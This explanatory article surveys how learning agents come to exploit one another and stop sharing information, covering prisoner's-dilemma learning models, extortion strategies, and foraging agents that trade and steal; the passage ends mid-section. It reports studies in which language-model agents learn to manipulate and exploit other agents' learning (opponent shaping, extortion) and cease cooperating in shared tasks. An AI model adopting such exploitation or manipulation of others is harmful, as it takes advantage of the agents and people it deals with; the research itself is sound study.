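# Emergent exploitation and the breakdown of information sharing among learning agents

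## How agents that learn for themselves can harm a group

Emergent exploitation occurs when some learning agents in a shared environment come to live off what others produce, although nobody designed them to. A learning agent is a program, robot or person whose behaviour changes with the results it gets. Exploitation is a lasting relation in which one agent gains by making another worse off, so a one-off gain does not count. Information sharing can break down for similar reasons. An agent that tells others where food is, or how to fix a fault, may get nothing back while they benefit, and may eventually stop telling them. Researchers have seen both patterns in two-player games, simulated foragers, robots and groups of AI chatbots that act on their own, and economists have long studied similar patterns among people.

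### Policies, rewards and ways of learning

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), an overview of machine learning in groups of agents, represents a policy as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a when the world is in state s. A foraging robot that sees food might walk towards it with probability 0.9 and wander off with probability 0.1.

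In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and acts. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that bring more reward more likely. The agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

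Learning can also happen by selection over generations, without any single agent having to change. Each agent carries a policy, more successful policies leave more copies, and small random variations produce new ones. Robots can do this while they work. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that send their neighbours the weights of their neural networks (the numbers that determine their behaviour), sometimes with an estimate of how well they have performed. Selection favours policies that leave more copies, even when an individual robot fares worse as a result. It can therefore produce robots that give up some of their own chance of survival to help others with related policies, much as animals help their kin.

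A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, often learns in another way. The model stays as its developer trained it, and only the text that the agent carries forward changes. Christine Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes this process in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 such agents pursue shared goals. After 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long the agent summarises it, and the next session begins with the updated memory in the prompt. The summaries tend to keep conclusions but drop the doubts and reasoning behind them, so an agent could hold a firm judgement about another agent long after losing the evidence for it.

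When agents adapt by writing notes, the behavior of the whole group can change. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) is a set of simulated worlds for testing language-model agents over repeated trials. In one of its tasks, cleaning a river puts the cleaner at a disadvantage but lets apples grow for everyone. The agents cleaned actively at first, but with nearly every model, the number who cleaned fell from trial to trial as the others concentrated on picking apples. The agents' own notes help explain this decline.

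### Why many learners differ from one

A single learner in an unchanging environment can rely on its past experience, because the same action in the same state brings the same reward on average. That stops being true once the other agents learn too. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other should always play paper, but as the first player adjusts, the best reply changes even though nothing visible about the game has changed. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) write in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that "the learning target moves". A generous policy may bring high rewards among generous partners and low rewards later, when some of them have learned to take without giving. Stealing brings the most reward while there are few thieves and many producers.

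An obvious remedy is to reward every agent for the whole group's result, but this makes it difficult to work out whose action earned the reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain this credit assignment problem with two agents that collect resources and both receive +1 whenever either of them picks one up. If one agent walks away from a resource just as the other collects one elsewhere, the first agent still gets +1, and its training strengthens the habit of walking away.

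It would be better to reward each agent for exactly what it contributed. This generally can't be calculated for a large group, because it requires comparing the performance of every possible subset of members, and twenty robots already form more than a million subsets. Designers therefore use approximations, often a score that each robot computes from its own observations. Cazenille and colleagues warn that even the slightest gap between such a score and the interest of the group can leave the group performing below its best. The population then settles into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, though all of them may be doing poorly.

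### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which what is best for each agent leaves all of them worse off. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) credits the idea to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who wrote about it in 1965. The best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, is older and involves only two players. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, either to cooperate (to share a find, say) or to defect (to keep it). A common set of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0:

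| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, for a total of 2, when they could have cooperated and got 3 each, for a total of 6. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs, so an agent that simply tries both actions and keeps the more rewarding one can end up defecting without any model of its partner.

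Repeating the game can change the result, because a player can respond to the other's last move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, and B plays the "grim" strategy: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. If A always cooperates, A can expect a total of 3/(1 − w). If A defects from the start, A gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good as defection when w is one half or more. If w is 0.9, A can expect 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting.

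Grim is a harsh form of reciprocity, which means cooperating more after the other party has cooperated than after it has defected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash described this strategy in comments on one of the first experiments with the game. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not simply defect throughout, as the theory for a game of known length says they should. (In the last round there is no future to protect, so both should defect; that leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start.)

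None of this guarantees cooperation. If B always defects, A's best response is to always defect too, however long the game lasts, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative one. Which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches depends on how they learn and where they start. They may also end up in a pattern where one regularly does better than the other.

### Stocks that run down and goods that nobody makes

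Larger groups face two main kinds of social dilemma, one over common-pool resources and the other over public goods, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. A common-pool resource is a stock that anyone can draw on and that shrinks with each unit taken. A public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others, but someone must give up money or effort to produce it. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) lists groundwater, fisheries, forests and public roads as common-pool resources, and communal irrigation systems and efforts against climate change as public goods.

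Five fishers share a pond that holds at most 100 fish, and the fish left at the end of each year multiply by 1.25. If the pond starts full and each fisher takes 4 fish a year, the remaining 80 grow back to 100, and this can continue indefinitely. If one fisher takes 8, the pond recovers only to 95. That fisher gains 4 extra fish, while the shortfall of 5, shared among all five, is a loss of 1 each. Every fisher has the same incentive to take more. If all five take 8 a year, the pond is empty in the fourth year, and each has caught about 25 fish in total. At 4 a year, each would have reached that total by the seventh year, and the pond would still be full. In the resource game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), one round in which everyone takes greedily from a full stock destroys it permanently.

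The danger with a public good is that nobody will produce it. Suppose ten villagers want to know which of several wells is safe. Testing the wells takes one villager 6 hours, and the answer saves each of the ten 2 hours. The village would save 20 hours in exchange for 6 hours of work. But the tester would spend 6 hours to save only 2, so each villager would rather be a free-rider, an agent that benefits from a good without helping to produce it. If they all wait for someone else to test the wells, nobody learns which one is safe.

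Experimenters often study this with the public goods game. Suppose ten players start with 10 coins each and can put coins into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten. If everyone contributes all their coins, each ends up with 30. A player who contributes nothing while the other nine contribute everything ends up with 37. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A player gains 7 coins by holding back, whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common stock works differently, because the less others take, the richer the stock and the more a person can gain by taking from it. The game also differs in that the group does best when everyone contributes everything, whereas leaving a pond or pasture completely unused is not the best outcome.

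Information is an especially pure public good because sharing it doesn't use it up. Once someone has found the safe well, they can tell one more person and still know where it is. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, the legal scholar Benkler accordingly puts the marginal cost of using existing information at zero, and asks why anyone would invest in producing what they cannot sell. Thousands of volunteers nevertheless built the Linux operating system, and Benkler argues that the problem of incentives becomes trivial once a project can draw on enough people and split the work into small enough pieces. If testing the wells were split into six one-hour jobs, a villager who enjoys the work or wants a reputation for it would need much less persuading. It is doubtful how far this applies to agents that learn only from a narrow reward, since pleasure and reputation matter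 to them only if they affect that reward.

Sharing information about something scarce puts an agent at a disadvantage. Ten agents can all know where a berry bush is, but they cannot all eat the same berries, so the one that announces the find gets less food. Cazenille and colleagues note that communication in a robot swarm evolves under the same competitive pressures as any other behaviour, and that robots can develop poorer signals because doing so gives them an advantage over their rivals.

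Cumulative harm is serious damage that builds up from many acts, each of which does a negligible amount. Suppose a shared computer can answer a million requests a day. A program that sends it 100 needless requests a day uses a ten-thousandth of that capacity, and no one notices. Ten thousand such programs use all of it. Trial and error does little to correct them, because each program's own reward is practically the same whether or not it sends its 100 requests. A rule that prohibits only acts that are damaging on their own would not catch any of these programs.

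### Exploitation without malice

None of these examples depends on greed or ill will. The prisoner's dilemma can arise whatever goals the players pursue. Two fundraisers for different charities can be caught in it as easily as two thieves. Under selection, a policy of taking from others can spread even if the agents have no goals, provided that those who take leave more copies. A robot that carries the policy need not have any representation of a victim. Language-model agents do write down reasons for what they do, but an observer can determine whether exploitation has occurred without them, from a record of who gained, who lost and for how long.

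Three questions help in comparing groups of learners. The first is what the agents take. Theft means taking, without return or consent, something another agent gathered, made or offered, and it leaves the victim with less. When an agent copies a discovery, the discoverer still knows it but may have less reason to look for the next one.

Agents can learn reciprocity for themselves, which can protect a group against exploitation. Designers can also add sanctions, which penalize an agent after it breaks a rule, or prevention, which builds a rule into the environment so that a forbidden action has no effect. Sanctions need somebody to detect the breach and punish it, at some loss to themselves. This work is a public good, so others can free-ride on it. Prevention covers only the actions that its designer thought of.

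Stealing can last only while others keep producing. Suppose a forager spends 2 units of energy gathering food that contains 10, and thieves take 4 of the 10. The forager still gains 4 units, so it will keep gathering if it has no better option, and the thieves can live off it for a long time. If they take 9, the forager loses 1 unit on each trip, and once it learns to stay at home, the thieves have nothing to steal.

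## Identical learners in a repeated game, where one comes to exploit the other

Two players with the same payoffs and the same learning rule can end up with one exploiting the other indefinitely. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players differ only in how they play at the start, and each then adjusts its play to raise its own payoff. The exploited player could stop cooperating at any time, but it would earn less if it did.

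### A strategy made of two probabilities

A player in this model responds only to what the other did in the last round. Its policy is therefore two numbers: p, the probability that it cooperates after the other has cooperated, and q, the probability that it cooperates after the other has defected. Game theorists call this a reactive strategy. A player that always defects has p = 0 and q = 0. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat also has p = 1, but it sometimes cooperates after a defection, so its q is above 0.

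The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that ignores what the other does.

While the strategies stay fixed, play settles down to steady rates. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 1 cooperates with probability q₁ after a defection and with r₁ more than that after a cooperation, so x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂. In the same way, x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Solving the two equations together gives

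x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

x₂ = (q₂ + r₂q₁) / (1 − r₁r₂)

Suppose player 1 has p = 3/8 and q = 0, while player 2 has p = 1 and q = 5/9. Then r₁ is 3/8 and r₂ is 4/9, and the formulas give x₁ = 1/4 and x₂ = 2/3. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, player 1 averages 3.25 per round, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and player 2 averages about 1.17. This is the most unequal relationship that can last under these payoffs.

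### How the players learn

Both players adjust their strategies, but much more slowly than they play, so each can measure accurately what an action brings. Player 1's two probabilities change at these rates:

rate of change of p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) × x₂ × G₁

rate of change of q₁ = q₁(1 − q₁) × (1 − x₂) × G₁

Player 2 follows the same equations with the subscripts swapped.

The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is largest when p₁ is one half and falls to zero at 0 and 1. A player that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it has little basis for comparing the two. The factor x₂ appears because player 1 uses p₁ only after player 2 has cooperated, so p₁ changes more slowly when player 2 cooperates less often. Player 1 uses q₁ after player 2 has defected, so the second equation has 1 − x₂ instead. G₁ is what player 1 gains by cooperating once instead of defecting, counting the effects on later rounds.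 When G₁ is positive, player 1 becomes more cooperative.

To calculate G₁, write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Cooperating once costs player 1 the difference T − R if player 2 cooperates in that round, and P − S if player 2 defects:

cost = x₂(T − R) + (1 − x₂)(P − S)

In return, player 2 is more likely to cooperate in the next round, by the amount r₂. That cooperation is worth R − S to player 1 if it cooperates in the same round, and T − P if it defects:

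return = r₂ × [x₁(R − S) + (1 − x₁)(T − P)]

G₁ is the return minus the cost, divided by 1 − r₁r₂. The division accounts for the further rounds in which the players keep responding to each other.

### Why the exploited player stays

Learning stops when the cost of cooperating equals the return for both players, as it does in the unequal pair above. For player 2, the exploited one, the cost is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.25, and the return is 3/8 × (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4) = 1.25. For player 1, both are 5/3.

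At this balance, any change to player 2's strategy lowers its payoff, as long as player 1's strategy stays the same. Player 2 cooperates in two thirds of rounds and gets 1.167 per round. If it always cooperated, player 1 would cooperate in three of every eight rounds, and player 2 would get 1.125. If it never cooperated, neither would player 1, and player 2 would get 1. Player 2 might do better by punishing player 1 for long enough to change what player 1 learns, but the learning rule treats the other player's strategy as fixed, so player 2 never tries this.

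Fujimoto and Kaneko found that such unequal states are stable only if

T − R − P + S > 0

The condition is that T − R is larger than P − S, so a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The exploiter mostly faces cooperation, so it has a stronger incentive to defect than the exploited player, which mostly faces defection.

For the payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 1, 0), the sum is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the condition holds. From a grid of 10,000 starting points, some pairs ended in mutual cooperation and others in mutual defection, but many ended in between, with one player cooperating more than the other. For (5, 4.5, 1, 0), the sum is −0.5, and every pair ended in either full cooperation or full defection. Unequal balance points exist for these payoffs too, but at each one a small step in either direction raises the player's payoff, so the learners move away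 from it until they reach an extreme. With the other three payoffs unchanged, exploitation lasts only if R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is below 4.

When the condition holds, there is a continuous range of stable unequal states. A pair that is slightly disturbed settles at a nearby state, usually also an unequal one, because nothing in the learning rule moves the players back towards equality. Fujimoto and Kaneko also let one player learn up to 30 times faster than the other, and the same unequal states remained stable. In the most unequal state, the two players together earn about 4.4 per round, compared with 6 from mutual cooperation.

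### Who exploits whom

Since the players follow the same rule, only their starting strategies can decide which of them becomes the exploiter. The connection between the two is surprisingly irregular. In one series of runs, with R set at 3.25, player 1 always started close to tit-for-tat, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Player 2 also started with p = 0.9, but its q varied:

| Player 2's starting q | Where the pair ended |
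|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both always cooperate |
| 0.25 | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 0.65 | Both always cooperate |
| 0.70 | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

At 0.10, each player punishes defection firmly enough for the other to learn to cooperate. At 0.25, they begin the same way, but player 2 becomes so forgiving that player 1 can defect with little consequence. Player 2 then cooperates even more to preserve the cooperation it still gets, which makes defecting more attractive to player 1.

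The exploitation that develops from 0.65 is too severe to last. Player 2 starts punishing, and eventually both return to full cooperation. From 0.70 the punishment goes further. Player 1 responds by cooperating almost regardless of what player 2 does, and the roles reverse. In this last case the eventual exploiter did not start out tougher, though an observer who saw only the final state could easily conclude that it had.

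The model leaves out chance, which matters because tiny differences at the start can have large effects. Real learners estimate their payoffs from limited experience, so near one of these boundaries an unlucky run of rounds could decide who exploits whom.

### A player that remembers more

In *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021) found that the less-informed player came to exploit the better-informed one. They matched a reactive player with one that also remembered its own last move. This second player adjusts four probabilities instead of two, and it can copy any reactive strategy. Against an opponent whose strategy never changed, it learned more slowly than a reactive learner but ended with a higher payoff.

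When both players learned, the advantage disappeared. Across 10,000 random starting combinations of strategies, only the reactive player ever ended up exploiting the other.

The extra memory makes a player more generous. It learns to always cooperate after a round in which it defected and the other player cooperated, and to sometimes cooperate again after mutual defection. Against an exploiter whose strategy is fixed, this raises the player's own payoff a little and the exploiter's much more. But the exploiter is also learning, and it takes advantage of the generosity by adopting what Fujimoto and Kaneko call narrow-minded tit-for-tat, in which it always defects after the other player defects and sometimes defects after the other player cooperates.

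The two strategies keep cycling, much as predator and prey populations do, with the exploiter defecting more when the other player becomes more generous. At the centre of the cycle, the exploiter earns 2.5 per round and the other player earns 1, no more than it would get from mutual defection. These results require the same payoff condition, T − R − P + S > 0. Across all 15 ways of remembering some or all of the last round, Fujimoto and Kaneko found only one pairing in which the player with the more complex memory exploited the player with the simpler memory.

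### From two learners to 2,500

Most agents have more than one partner, so what they learn from one can affect how they treat the rest. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents with reactive strategies. At each step, every agent plays the whole population and then shifts its p and q in the direction that raises its average payoff fastest. The size of the shift depends on the agent's learning rate.

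In this version of the game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. If a player cooperates a little more, it pays c for each extra act, and its partner responds with r extra acts, each worth b. Cooperating more is therefore worthwhile only when br exceeds c, or in other words when the partner's degree of reciprocity is above c/b. The player's own strategy affects the size of the gain or loss, but not whether it is a gain or a loss. The exact slopes of player 1's payoff are

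slope in p₁ = (br₂ − c)(q₁r₂ + q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

slope in q₁ = (br₂ − c)(1 − q₂ − p₁r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is one half. A learner that cooperates at random, with p = q = 0.5, has r = 0, which makes both denominators 1. If its partner has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the partner's r is 0.8, and the learner's slope in p is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.15. The slope in q is the same. With a learning rate of 0.2, the learner raises both probabilities by 0.03, to 0.53, and its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.259. If the partner instead has p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, its r is 0.2, both slopes are −0.15, and the learner lowers both probabilities to 0.47.

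In a population, the learner averages these slopes over its partners. If a quarter of them are of the first type and the rest are of the second, the average slope is −0.075 and the learner moves to 0.485. An agent with a learning rate of 0.01 would move only to 0.499, and one with a rate of 0.39 would move to 0.471.

Wolfe and Plotkin started the agents with random strategies, so only about one in eight reciprocated strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Both p and q began to fall. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs close to zero. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, cooperation declined similarly at first but then recovered. The population approached generous tit-for-tat, with p close to 1 and q close to one half, and payoffs were almost as high as if everyone always cooperated.

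The outcome depends on the slow learners. Early on, the slopes lower p and q together, and both soon become low in fast learners. Once most of the population defects, the slopes lower q almost entirely. Against a population of constant defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p in the simulation, which keeps all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. A slow learner that began with a high p has hardly changed it by then, so it stops forgiving defections (low q) but still returns cooperation (high p). Enough of these agents survive to make cooperation worthwhile for others.

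Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by switching the learning rates at the point where no agent forgave any more. A population that had reached this point with varied rates still recovered after they gave every agent the same low rate, and one that had reached it with equal rates still collapsed after they varied them. The outcome depended on how many agents with a high p were left by then.

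Generosity also has a limit in this model. If the agents' q rises above 1 − c/b, their degree of reciprocity falls below the threshold, and defecting against them becomes profitable. Near the end of the simulation, some agents began to exploit the others in this way. The others became less forgiving, and nearly all the defectors returned to cooperating. One agent alternated between cooperating and defecting for longer, but its swings grew smaller.

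In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, T is b, R is b − c, P is 0 and S is −c, so T − R − P + S is 0. With these payoffs, two learners in Fujimoto and Kaneko's model could reach only mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so Wolfe and Plotkin's results don't show that adding players removes exploitation. Fujimoto and Kaneko's model explains how inequality between two learners can last, while Wolfe and Plotkin's explains whether a population ends up cooperating. Nobody has shown in either model how varied learning rates would affect a large population when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

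Both models give the same limit on how forgiving a stable cooperator can be. The value of q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which equals 1 − c/b in Wolfe and Plotkin's game. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is one third.

Populations can also reach cooperation without varied learning rates. A population with equal rates recovered when Wolfe and Plotkin added small random errors to its learning, although an isolated pair with the same errors still ended in mutual defection. Varied populations were more resilient, however. When Wolfe and Plotkin pushed some agents away from generous tit-for-tat, the varied populations recovered in all 500 trials, while the equal ones recovered in none of their 500.

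### Agents that steer another's learning

So far, every learner has treated the others as fixed. A player that knows its opponent is learning can do much better. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies, which tie the two players' payoffs together. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can ensure that whatever it earns above 1 is three times what its opponent earns above 1. It does this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. The opponent can then raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which earns it about 1.91 per round and the extortioner about 3.73.

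Extortion needs one player who keeps a fixed strategy and another who adapts, whereas in Fujimoto and Kaneko's model both players adapt. Researchers have also trained agents to choose their behaviour for its effect on what an opponent learns, which they call opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts two surprising early results. In work published in 2018, agents that took their opponent's next learning step into account arrived at tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners kept defecting. In 2022, agents that learned to shape opponents without a built-in model of how those opponents learn arrived at Press and Dyson's extortion.

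Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained the learning rule itself. Their shaping agent sees only its own payoffs and the moves both players make. When it played an ordinary learner, both started by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the ordinary learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and the shaping agent 16.4%. The shaping agent produced this result by changing its behaviour over time. When the matches were rerun with it playing its final strategy throughout, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

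One language-model agent can also learn to exploit another. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents built on a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and each earned 1 per round. The researchers then replaced one of them with a shaper. The ordinary agent updated its model after every game of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five games. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes, so its training rewarded it for how its moves affected the opponent's later behaviour. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent earned 0.10.

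During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. As a control, giving an ordinary learner a fuller record of past moves did not produce the same exploitation.

An agent that always defects is sure of at least 1 per round in this game, so the victim, with 0.10, was far from its best response, unlike the exploited player in Fujimoto and Kaneko's model, which had already found its own. The result therefore shows that a shaper can lead a learner into a poor strategy, but not how long the learner would keep that strategy if it went on training against an opponent that now hardly ever cooperated. Garcia Segura and colleagues also used only one small model, whose agents chose between two one-letter moves and could not talk to each other.

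Shaping can also benefit the opponent. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, the shaper led an opponent with ordinary payoffs to cooperate, and the opponent earned 2.86 per round instead of 1.

### When both sides extort

If two players both held rigidly to Press and Dyson's strategy, each one's gain above 1 would have to be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so each player would earn 1. The outcome can be very different if the extortioners are also learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that this could explain why agents that shape each other sometimes cooperate. An extortioner makes cooperating more rewarding for its opponent than defecting, so when two learning extortioners meet, each responds to the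 other's incentives and both become more cooperative.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested this explanation one stage at a time. They first trained an agent against many fixed, randomly chosen strategies, and it learned to work out what kind of opponent it faced during a game and adapt its play. They then froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, exploiting its readiness to adapt to push it into unfair cooperation. Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative within each game, and further training strengthened the change.

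The same result appeared without the separate stages when agents played half of their games against another learner and half against random fixed strategies. This is stronger evidence for mutual extortion than the behaviour of Lee and colleagues' agent, because each agent was still maximising only its own reward. Lee and colleagues' agent cooperated with copies of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds, but when they trained it against copies, they credited both players with their average payoff, which directly favours cooperation.

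The varied opponents were essential. When Weis and colleagues trained agents only against another learner, both agents ended up defecting. Agents also defected if they knew from the start of each game whom they were playing, because they had no need to work out an opponent's strategy from its moves. They therefore never developed the readiness to adapt that leaves an agent open to extortion.

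## Foraging agents that learn to trade, steal and pay off thieves

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents could walk, pick up food and put it down, but they had no action for trading, stealing, fighting or punishing. They still learned to trade. In some runs, one agent also learned to interfere with the others' trades, and another learned to leave food for the interfering agent first. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players are given the moves cooperate and defect and only have to learn when to use them.

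### The Trading Game

Garbus and Pollack's environment, the Trading Game, is a grid with a patch of food near each corner. Every morning the two patches on the left grow five fruits each, and the two on the right grow five greens each. An agent can move in four directions, stay where it is, pick up all the fruit or all the greens on its cell, or put down half a unit of either. It sees the 7-by-7 square of cells around it, including where other agents are and what they carry. Agents can't take food that another agent is carrying, but food on the ground goes to whichever agent picks it up first.

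At every step, an agent automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it has. It receives a reward of 0.1 for eating only one kind of food and 1 for eating both. It also receives a reward of 1 for each unit of newly grown food it picks. Picking up food that another agent has put down earns no bonus, since agents could otherwise accumulate rewards by repeatedly dropping and collecting the same food.

Day and night last 24 steps each. An agent in the dark loses up to 10 points a step, enough to cancel ten steps of eating both foods. A campfire in the middle of the grid lights a 3-by-3 area where agents avoid the penalty. A day is long enough to empty one patch, but an agent that gathers both foods by itself has to stay out for part of the night. An agent usually does better if it gathers one food and waits by the fire.

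Trade is worth a lot there. Suppose an agent reaches the fire at nightfall with 4 greens and no fruit. Eating only greens earns it 2.4 over the night. If it swaps 1.5 greens for 1.5 fruits, it can eat both foods for 15 steps and only greens for the other 9, which earns it 15.9.

All four agents have the same abilities and reward function, and each maximises only its own reward. Each has its own neural network, which Garbus and Pollack trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a policy only a little at each update. The networks have memory, so an agent can respond to what happened earlier in an episode. Each episode ends at midnight on the fourth day.

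### How trade began

After about 10,000 training iterations, the agents had learned to forage by day and return to the fire at night. For roughly 45,000 more iterations, they did not trade and ate only what they had gathered. They occasionally dropped food because PPO picks actions partly at random during training. An agent that drops food and gets nothing back learns to drop less.

At around 55,000 iterations the agents began to exchange food, at first only half a unit in total over three nights. The amount leveled off thousands of iterations later. By then, in four of the five trials, the agents had formed two pairs that together exchanged about nine fruits and nine greens over three nights, or 1.5 of each per pair per night. Garbus and Pollack consider this close to the practical maximum, since an agent eats between half a unit and one unit on the walk back to the fire.

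They explain the change much like tit-for-tat. When one agent accidentally drops food, the agent that picks it up is rewarded. If that agent drops food in return, the first agent benefits from dropping too, and both do it more often, even if neither intends to influence the other.

Ten further trials, in which one food grew six to a patch and the other four, support part of this account. At first, agents with the plentiful food gave much of it away, because they had more than they could eat and lost nothing by dropping it. Agents with the scarce food then began to offer some in return, and regular trade followed. The exchange rate settled near one for one, although the supplies stood at three to two, and Garbus and Pollack do not explain why.

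### A swap that a partner cannot cheat

In the routine that Garbus and Pollack call "drop-swap", two trading partners stand on neighbouring cells. Each puts half a unit of food on its own cell, the two change places, and each picks up what the other has left. They then walk back and start again. No pair in any trial used the simpler method of meeting on one cell, putting both foods down and picking them up.

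Keeping their distance gives the agents time to take back an offer. An agent that has just put down a fruit is still standing on it and needs one action to recover it. Its partner needs two, one to step onto the cell and one to pick up the fruit. The agent can therefore wait to see whether its partner has put anything down before leaving its own fruit.

Garbus and Pollack tested this by taking control of trained agents and making them cheat. In one version, the cheating agent put food down, waited for its partner to do the same, then took its own food back before trying to take the partner's. In the other, it tried to take the partner's food without offering any. They tried both versions with every agent in the four trials that had produced stable pairs, but could not trick any of the partners. Each partner took back the food it had offered, returning to its original cell first if necessary.

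The agents guard their food more closely than its value would suggest. Losing half a unit reduces an agent's later reward by about 0.5, while Garbus and Pollack put the gain from a completed swap at around 4.5, so an agent that ignored occasional thefts would lose little. Garbus and Pollack reason that guarding is worthwhile because it gets the partner to make an offer. A partner that could take the food for free would have little reason to put down any of its own.

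### Outsiders get through

The routine works less well against a third agent, because food lies unattended while the partners change places. Pairs always left at least one empty cell between themselves and the other pair, and Garbus and Pollack suspected that the gap was also a defence. They took control of each agent in turn and sent it to interfere with the other pair. The intruders took food from seven of the eight pairs.

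Some pairs ignored intruders completely. Others would not start trading while an intruder stood next to them, and some stopped trading after losing food in their first swap. The same pair could be wary of one intruder and let another steal freely, because each agent's network receives separate information about every other agent and can learn a different response to each.

Garbus and Pollack suggest that the variation depends on when each pair discovers trade. If both pairs discover it at about the same time, an agent soon gains more from trading with its partner than from raiding its neighbours, so few raids occur and neither pair learns to resist them. If one pair discovers trade much earlier, the other two agents have a strong incentive to steal until they discover it themselves, and the early pair has to learn to protect its food. On this account, a longer gap should lead to stronger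 defences in the early pair. They did not test the idea because they had no clear way to measure how well a pair defended itself.

The researchers were steering the thieves in the seven successful raids, so the raids show how vulnerable the pairs were but not how often agents stole from one another when left alone. A human thief may also be cleverer than any the pairs had met in training.

The agents' willingness to trade with unfamiliar partners varied as much as their defence did. When Garbus and Pollack kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire and left the agent with a member of the other pair, some of these new pairings traded almost as much as established partners did. Others exchanged half a unit, and many exchanged nothing. Most agents had learned to trade more reliably with a particular partner than with whoever had the right food.

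### The agent that leaves food for a rival

The fifth trial went differently because the agents did not spread evenly over the patches. Garbus and Pollack identify the four agents by colour. Purple visited one patch of each food and accepted a small penalty for coming home late, so it had little need to trade. Blue and orange shared the other fruit patch, and pink had the other greens patch to itself. As a result, two agents had fruit to spare and only one had spare greens.

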